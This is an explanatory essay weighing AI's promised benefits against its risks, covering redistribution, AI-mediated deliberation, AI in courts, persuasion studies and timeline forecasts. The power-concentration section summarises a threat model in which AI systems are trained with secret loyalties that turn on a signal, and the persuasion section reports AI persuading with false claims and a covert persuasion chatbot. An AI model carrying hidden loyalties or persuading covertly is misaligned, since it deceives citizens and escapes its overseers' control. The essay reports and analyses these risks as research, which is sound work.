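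Both schemes need a tax that AI's owners can't avoid. Amodei suggests taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, but concede that it would slow growth and drive investment abroad. If capital earns 5% a year, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country will have twice as much there as in the high-tax country after about a decade. At returns of 100%, this takes a year. They therefore want countries to coordinate, although a country that refused might grow too powerful for the others to punish.

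Such taxes would also do little for countries with no AI companies or wealthy investors of their own. Unless rich governments agreed to share the proceeds, a basic income funded by them could make life comfortable in California without helping people in Congo.

### Would governments still want to share?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments may lose the will to share the benefits of AI. They write that governments and companies invest in people because people earn them money and can threaten their power by voting or revolting. An educated worker pays more tax, so a government gains from building schools. If AI produced most of the revenue, that gain would disappear. Competition would also discourage sharing, because a state that spent its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that spent it on more AI.

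Drago and Laine take their evidence from rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals instead of taxes on workers. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because AI won't run out and could replace the officials and soldiers that an oil state still needs.

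But their own sources show how much politics matters. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of just over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. *Position* therefore goes too far in grouping Oman with countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the Gulf monarchies' generous welfare largely to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear.

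Democracies offer a stronger counterexample. Most American pensioners do little paid work, yet about a third of federal spending goes to Social Security and Medicare, which provide retirement income and health care for older people. Pensioners vote, and younger people expect to need the same support. The comparison is imperfect because today's pensioners paid taxes while they worked and current workers still supply most of the revenue.

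Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They call it hopeless to keep people necessary by steering technology. Drago and Laine want to try, by developing tools that help workers instead of replacing them, and they also want stronger democratic institutions.

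LessWrong commenters on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that economic incentives act slowly, and that a coup or propaganda using AI is a more urgent danger. Drago and Laine answered that coups become easier once the economy no longer needs most people. The timing of reforms therefore matters. They cite research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it discovered oil in 1969. *Position* argues for passing its proposed tax now for the same reason, before governments can do without their citizens' work.

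## Could AI improve government and reduce conflict?

AI can already help judges, officials and small groups of citizens with some of their work, and it will probably help them more. We have much less reason to expect it to favour democracy over dictatorship, or peace over war. A government can use the same system to advise citizens on their rights and to monitor them, and a country that gains security from a lead in AI may frighten others.

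### What Amodei promises

Amodei has written more about government than anyone else who promises abundance. In his 2024 essay, he calls AI the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". He thinks it could help judges apply vague standards, such as "cruel and unusual punishment", more evenly, though he doesn't want it to replace them. He also thinks AI could help citizens find common ground and give each person a patient adviser on everything the law entitles them to. In his view, democracies could offer people in other countries AI services that dictators can't block, and a coalition of democracies could use its lead in AI to secure peace.

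Amodei is much less confident about these ideas than about his health forecasts. He sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace". Unlike a disease, a dictator can use AI to defend himself, through better propaganda and surveillance. Amodei thinks the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely" without great effort, and admits that his ideas for better government may be "unrealistically utopian".

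### Finding common ground

The best test of whether AI can reduce conflict among citizens is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which tried Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. Google DeepMind named the system after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that people who reason together under fair conditions will come to agree.

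Each member of a group privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The program used those predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked these and criticised the winner, and the program wrote revised versions for a second vote. Each question took about 15 minutes.

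In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. On average, the gap between the larger and smaller camps grew by about eight percentage points, so roughly four people in a hundred changed sides. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge.

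The machine took account of minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the average divided group, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those written after the criticisms.

These results are good, but the human competition could have been stronger, since the mediators had been trained by the researchers to write group statements but were not professionals. Groups converged in a similar way when a human's statement won, so the benefit may come from private mediation in general. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group may get an inaccurate statement. The participants had nothing at stake, since nobody had to pay a tax or accept a new prison as a result.

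Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Participants' opinions moved in a common direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier to claim asylum rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not move.

Later work has mostly addressed scale and trust. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for agreement at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters, and anyone could inspect the statement at each level. But people would still have to read, write and come back, and *Habermolt* (2026) identifies their limited attention as the remaining constraint. Its solution is to have AI representatives deliberate for them,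 which saves time but removes the chance that people will change their own minds.

Many people may not want to take part in discussions run by AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reviews a study in which participants were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection from the political theorist Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted people to steer discussion towards consensus. A program that searches for the most agreeable wording might hide a disagreement that people need to settle.

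Tessler and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper that a useful statement can also list what a group disagrees about. They think some of the most practical uses are local, such as school boards and neighbourhood associations. That seems right, because those groups already have to make decisions together. They mention negotiations between countries as a more speculative use, where all sides would first have to agree to use the machine.

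### Courts

Pakistan has run the largest trial of AI in courts. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and 2.26 million cases were pending at the end of 2024, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half of the national total, into three groups. One group received the AI assistant JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. Another received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training.

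Summaries of the paper report that judges resolved 6.3% more cases, and the gains seem to depend on the targeted training. Judges used the assistant mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. The training moved them towards improving text, where a judge can easily spot a mistake, and away from open legal questions, where checking takes longer. A 6% gain is worth having, especially from such a cheap tool, but it is like raising the number of judges from 2 to about 2.1 per 100,000 people, which would still leave Pakistan very short of judges.

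Speed is also a different goal from fairness. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. The judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent.

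Many people would call the machine's decision fairer, since sympathy was legally irrelevant. Others think a good judge should notice when the rules produce a cruel result. Pakistan's Supreme Court took the second view in April 2025, according to Dawn's *AI platforms such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek can enhance judicial efficiency*. The court welcomed AI as an aid but held that AI cannot replicate the "moral, ethical, and empathic reasoning" central to judging.

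Consistency also depends on which model a court buys. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated such tests on several models and got different results. The court that heard a case affected GPT-4.1 in the opposite direction from other models and human judges. They point out that real cases make poor tests, because people often dispute the correct answer and the judgment may be in a model's training data. If thousands of courts used one model, they would also share its mistakes, whereas today's judges make different ones.

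### Public services

Amodei's adviser would meet a real need. Policy in Practice, a British consultancy, estimated in 2025 that people in the UK fail to claim about £24 billion a year in benefits and discounts. In January 2026 the British government announced that Anthropic would help build an assistant for its website, GOV.UK, starting with advice for job seekers.

Trials inside government offices have given mixed results. When 20,000 British civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months in late 2024, they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Both findings may be true, because officials who write emails faster may write more of them. A tool called Consult has done better at a narrower task. It sorted more than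 2,000 public responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, and its results nearly matched those of human officials.

AI advisers also need to be accurate. In October 2026 researchers for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting in the American midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported that 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the non-profit said it got similar results on the website. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, since the correct rules are public.

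Governments also choose what to use automated systems to find. The Australian government wanted to recover money, so from 2015 to 2019 it ran a scheme known as Robodebt, which used a crude automatic calculation to demand about A$1.7 billion that some 433,000 people on welfare did not owe. A more sophisticated system could have compared the same records to find people who were receiving too little.

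### Persuasion and free information

Amodei hopes that AI will help truth spread, but the evidence suggests it can spread almost anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading AI models with people paid to defend positions on British policy in typed conversations with strangers. The strangers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after talking. The table gives the average shift compared with a chat about something unrelated.

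| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI held to human typing speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | About 14 |

The AI was more persuasive than humans because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and listeners could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and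 the humans' effect had almost disappeared.

The researchers had paid people to have these conversations, and voters seldom choose to argue about policy with a machine. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 people used it for a month. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

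This hidden campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no vote, that is about one percentage point versus 21. Four in ten users never saw the argument, even after the researchers added features to bring up economic topics. Users in the hidden-persuasion group also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

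A company that wanted to manipulate voters through a popular chatbot would therefore gain little and might lose customers. That is reassuring for countries where people can switch chatbots and outsiders can audit them. A dictatorship could allow only one chatbot and train it, rather than just instruct it, to favour the government. Velez and colleagues tested neither the lack of rivals nor this kind of training. They also warn that even a one-point effect could matter in a close election.

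Amodei thinks repressive governments survive by keeping people from realising how many others share their discontent. He imagines giving everyone an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Yuyu Chen and David Yang, 2019) reports mixed results from an experiment with uncensored information in Beijing. The researchers gave university students free software to get around China's internet controls. Nearly half never used it, and access alone changed almost nothing. But when the researchers also temporarily paid students to read foreign news, many kept reading it, and their views of the government became more critical.

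A persuasive assistant might provide the encouragement those students needed. That is the best argument for Amodei's idea, but someone would first have to get the assistant past the censors and keep it available.

### How AI could concentrate power

Rulers have always needed many people to help them, and those people could refuse. AI could replace many of these helpers.

Surveillance is the easiest job to automate. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. If each person speaks about 16,000 words a day, a transcript of everything they said would come to about 330 billion tokens a day. At 10 cents per million tokens, a price that small language models had reached by 2025, having a model read it all would cost about $33,000 a day, or $12 million a year. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost more. Automation would also remove the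 chance that a human agent takes pity on someone.

Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that Chinese local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests.

Soldiers can also check abuses of power by refusing orders. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Amodei warned in June 2026 that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained people would resist. He proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and giving courts or a legal panel an "off switch" for those used abroad. He also proposed giving anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's.

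Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, set out how a small group might take over a country, even an established democracy. They describe three dangers:

1. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person. An official who objects would no longer slow anything down.
2. Someone who trains AI systems could give them secret loyalties. If the army then adopted those systems, they could all turn at once on a signal.
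3. A few people could get exclusive use of the strongest systems for planning, weapons design or hacking, and nobody else could match them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. Anthropic has adopted part of this. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power has historically needed, and to refuse to help. Such refusals would stop an ordinary user but give less protection against someone inside the company who could retrain the model. Amodei accepts that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with AI alone.

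Nobody yet has a robot army, and a would-be dictator would need to hide plans for a coup from rivals who also have AI. This makes a sudden coup less likely while several groups have similar systems. That protection is weaker if one group gets far ahead, or if an army buys all its systems from one supplier.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could also lose influence without a coup or any AI plotting against them. In their view, the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on people's work, attention and cooperation. Companies replace workers with AI because rivals do, and governments replace officials to save money. As each institution needs people less, it has less reason to respond to them. These changes reinforce one another, since richer AI companies can pay for more lobbying, and voters with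 less influence find it harder to regulate those companies. The intelligence curse is a similar argument about governments' motives, but this one also covers culture.

One answer is that well-behaved AI advisers would warn people about this and help them resist. That would help if people could act together on the warning, but a shop owner whose adviser opposes automation in general may still have to automate to stay in business. The argument for this risk is more speculative than the one about coups, because nobody has measured how much of a government's care for its citizens comes from needing them. The process would also leave more time for correction than a coup, as long as elections still work.

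### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's proposal for peace between countries begins with an "entente", a coalition of democracies that gets ahead in AI and stays ahead. In his 2024 version, the coalition would secure its supply of chips, keep chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its aims. Eventually, even its enemies would do better by joining than by competing.

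His 2026 version adds that members must reject AI-powered repression at home, and that each country would keep control of its own affairs. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

Critics think the plan would make the danger worse. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), argues that nobody wins a race to build powerful AI if nobody knows how to control it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects to Amodei's adversarial framing and commitment to racing but agrees with him about export controls on chips. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating China as an existential threat.

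The other difficulty is that, if a three-year lead would be decisive, a government about to fall that far behind has a strong reason to act first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect countries to sabotage any rival's project that seems close to dominance, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres.

Amodei's defence is that other countries will build powerful AI whatever democracies do, so holding back would give the lead to governments that would use it for repression. He also expects a lead built on chip controls to make safety rules easier to coordinate among the countries that have the chips. This is a serious argument, because a country with a large lead can slow down without losing it. But Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been only about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023,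 which leaves little time to slow down.

The nearest historical precedent is discouraging. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it offered to give them up under international control, but only after other countries had been barred from building their own. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. AI differs because it could benefit a coalition's partners far more than atomic energy did, and because chips are much harder to make in secret than Amodei's critics sometimes acknowledge. Still, a government that fears for its survival may not accept better medicine as compensation.

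### Why better government is harder to forecast than a cure

People with very different politics agree that fewer children should die of malaria, so researchers can judge a treatment by counting deaths. Few political questions have an agreed measure of success. When groups using the Habermas Machine became more favourable to asylum seekers, some voters would have seen progress and others a reason to distrust the machine. To extrapolate a trend towards better government, researchers would first have to choose whose idea of better government to use.

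Opponents also adapt. Bacteria evolve resistance, but they can't plan or do research of their own, as political opponents can. If one party uses AI to win votes, the other can buy the same AI, and both might end up where they started, but with more persuasion aimed at voters. Amodei's idea of returns to intelligence therefore works better for biology than for politics, where much of the extra intelligence would go into defeating opponents.

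The promised gains in government that most resemble those in medicine are the easiest to believe. Nearly everyone wants shorter court queues and fewer unclaimed pensions, and officials can count both. Forecasts about political freedom have been less accurate. Amodei himself recalls that American policymakers once expected trade to make China more liberal as it grew richer. China's leaders understood that theory too, and they kept the trade while tightening their control of the internet.

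## How good are the forecasts behind these dates?

In the past five years forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would soon be able to do. But promises that science would soon transform medicine or daily life have usually been too optimistic. A date for a cure depends on both kinds of forecast, because Amodei counts his 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI.

### When does the clock start?

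In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. In June 2026 he thought it was likely if AI's scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". These laws describe the regular improvement in models as companies train them with more computing power. Another year or two would put the arrival of powerful AI between mid-2027 and mid-2028, about eight and a half to nine and a half years before his late-2036 deadline for the cures.

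The best-known evidence for such dates comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. If that continued, models would manage a working month of 170 hours by September 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours by October 2028. Amodei's definition requires tasks that last days or weeks, so the trend fits his dates.

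The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and much of a scientist's work has none. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried models on work that needs judgement. Its staff asked them to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models are improving, though, and METR rated the newest ones "borderline above the bar" at designing tests and those from a year earlier clearly below it.

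Models also do worse on AI companies' everyday work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. He calculated that benchmark-based estimates of this length were 33 times OpenAI's own measurements on its internal work, and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's pace it would delay the forecast dates by only a year and a half. The delay could be much longer if performance improves more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

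The time-horizon scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Human times for long tasks are also often guesses, and in January METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

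Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard the horizon is to predict. In January she guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March a new model was at about 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. In November the figure was 27 hours, close to her original guess, although METR had switched to harder tasks by then.

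Surveys of experts give later dates, and the dates depend heavily on how the question is framed. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the 50% date was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

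At the end of 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave even odds of general AI by 2031. Their question requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car, whereas the powerful AI Amodei describes has no body. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, used METR's trend to suggest a timeline of about three years. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute was vaguer, calling general AI plausible "in the coming years".

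| Forecast made | By whom | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2047 |
| December 2024 | Metaculus | General AI, including some robotics | Even odds by 2031 |
| Early 2026 | *METR Time Horizons* | General AI | Median about 2029 |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | Likely by mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling laws hold |

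### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The case for the earliest dates rests on AI improving AI. The non-profit METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal company data to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the main result as roughly double the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

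Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned in four steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
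2. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.
4. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close.

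The equal weighting in the second step is an assumption, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found a much smaller effect in a trial, although the trial compared a newer model with an older one rather than with no AI. People using the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older one achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times on a single programming task.

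If Cotra is right, a tenfold gain in researchers' work has only doubled the pace of AI progress, even though AI researchers run their experiments on computers and seldom wait years for a result. Medical research should gain less from the same help because its results take longer. Her estimate also supports shorter timelines, because each improved model can speed up work on the next. She calculates that simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz broadly agrees with the extrapolation but says the estimates could be wrong or some bottleneck could slow progress.

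Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI speeds up its own research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report Google published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and said that people remained involved. On 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in improving itself was a major factor in the quality of the company's recent models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks.

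Both statements could be true, since AI might help finish and release models faster without changing the yearly rate of improvement. They also had different purposes. The safety report treats faster AI research as a risk to assess, while an executive speaking to a newspaper has reason to present it as an achievement.

### Do current models count as powerful AI?

Some AI leaders speak as if the forecast milestones had already been reached. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) disputes this. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said general AI had arrived, according to the engineering newsletter Latent Space. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of a difficult mathematics benchmark.

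The models of late 2026 do not meet all the requirements on Amodei's list. They meet the first in mathematics, where AI has proved famous conjectures, but not across most fields. Companies can already run many copies at once, as OpenAI did when it ran its model on thousands of open problems. The models are weakest on the third requirement, working alone for days or weeks as a good employee would. In June METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

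Newer models have the same weakness. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

But the gap is closing quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best result had risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Powerful AI in 2027 or 2028 is therefore a reasonable forecast, but Amodei's timeline starts when it arrives, which has not happened yet.

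### Forecasts of the benefits

Few forecasters attach probabilities to cures, but experts have long predicted when cures will arrive. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, sent panels of experts several rounds of questionnaires about future breakthroughs, including much of what AI companies now promise.

| Event | Median forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
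|---|---|---|
| Controlled fusion power | 1985 | No power plant |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Vaccines only for particular diseases |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | French doctors reported the first clear success in 2000 |
| Chemical control of ageing that adds 50 years to life | 2050 | Open |

The panel was right about gene therapy, where it had to judge only whether treating some defects would be feasible. It was far too hopeful about general immunisation, which would have required success against nearly every infection. Amodei's promise of "relics of the past" likewise depends on success in nearly every case.

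In a more recent lifespan forecast, published in 2021, Michael Pearce and Adrian Raftery used records of people who had lived past 110 to estimate the greatest age anyone would reach by 2100. They gave a 68% chance that someone would reach 127 and a 13% chance that someone would reach 130, and thought 135 extremely unlikely. These odds are for a single record-holder anywhere in the world, while Amodei's 150 is meant for ordinary people. Pearce and Raftery's method also assumes that nobody finds a way to slow ageing, so their forecast leaves out the breakthrough Amodei expects.

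### Promises that have come due

A forecast can be right about wealth but wrong about how people will live. Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and would work about 15 hours a week. His forecast of incomes was good for both the United States and Britain. But American private-sector employees still average about 34 hours a week, because people took much of the gain as more goods instead of more free time.

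In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and they still can't. He was eventually right about chess and may yet be right about work, but a patient who planned around his dates would have been badly misled.

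The American campaign against cancer missed its goals by more. In 1969 campaigners bought newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer, and some hoped for a cure by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971. In the mid-1980s the National Cancer Institute set a goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000. The rate fell by about 6% between 1985 and 2000.

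When scientists announced the first draft of the human genome in June 2000, President Clinton said it was conceivable that his generation's grandchildren would "know the term cancer only as a constellation of stars". Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected a "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years. Some treatments, such as a combination pill for cystic fibrosis, have since changed patients' lives, but medicine as a whole has not changed that much. Sequencing itself improved far more, with the cost per human genome falling from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 twenty years later.

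Cheap solar panels and the Covid vaccines also came early, but the clearest cases are in AI. In 2021 professional forecasters expected the best AI to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, and it scored 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, highly accurate forecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Two companies' models reached it in July 2025. Even people close to the subject were surprised in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

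### Which past cases are a fair comparison?

Forecasters often begin by asking how often similar predictions came true, but the answer depends on which predictions count as similar. Amodei's forecast looks very unlikely to come true when compared with past promises about cancer and the genome, but quite reasonable when compared with recent forecasts about AI. Lists of failed promises also exaggerate the failure rate, because people enjoy retelling failures and tend to forget dull predictions that came true.

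Supporters argue that no earlier promise is comparable, because none involved machines that could do the research themselves. That is a good argument about discovery but a weak one about testing drugs in people, which works much as it did in 2000. It is fairer to split the promise into steps and compare each with its own past. The arrival of powerful AI should be compared with recent forecasts of AI abilities, clinical trials with past trial lengths and pass rates, and adoption with the years that other cures took to reach patients. Only discovery lacks a good precedent, so most reasonable disagreement should be about that step.

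A forecaster's interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't show that the forecast is false. Anthropic profits if investors believe in its technology, and METR's staff worry about AI's dangers, yet both think AI progress is speeding up. A misleading statement in sale documents can lead to a lawsuit, which may help explain why Anthropic's founders were more cautious there than Amodei was in his video.

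### How to make a promise testable

A forecast that others can check needs an event, a date and a probability. "Relics of the past" has a date but no event or probability. The table restates three of the promises as events that a public body could confirm.

| Promise | Testable event | Deadline | Who would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer becomes a relic | The US death rate, adjusted for age, is at least 95% below its 2023 level | 2036 | American Cancer Society |
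| Alzheimer's becomes a relic | A drug that at least halved new cases of impairment in a randomised trial has FDA approval | End of 2036 | FDA |
| Energy becomes "wildly abundant" | American homes pay under 5 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2025 money | 2039 | Energy Information Administration |

The Alzheimer's event is much easier than the promise, so if it looks unlikely, the promise must be more so.

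Neither Amodei nor Altman has given a probability for these events. Forecasters usually score a probability with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 60% forecast scores 0.16 or 0.36. Confident mistakes therefore score worst, and forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe.

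Readers can begin to check the 2036 forecast in January 2030. On the fastest timetable for a new Alzheimer's drug, the first volunteer takes a dose by then. If no drug aimed at a newly found cause has reached that stage, the forecast will depend on repurposing an older medicine.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose the event is that a new drug prevents Alzheimer's and reaches most people at risk in rich countries by the end of 2036. Four things must happen, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

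- Powerful AI arrives by the end of 2028: 0.8.
- It helps scientists find the right target and a good drug in time: 0.5.
- The drug passes its trials and wins approval in time: 0.5.
- It reaches most of the people who need it: 0.7.

The chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14%. These numbers are illustrative, and the third and fourth are generous given how little time the fastest timetable leaves. Someone can therefore think each step is at least an even bet and still expect the promise to fail.

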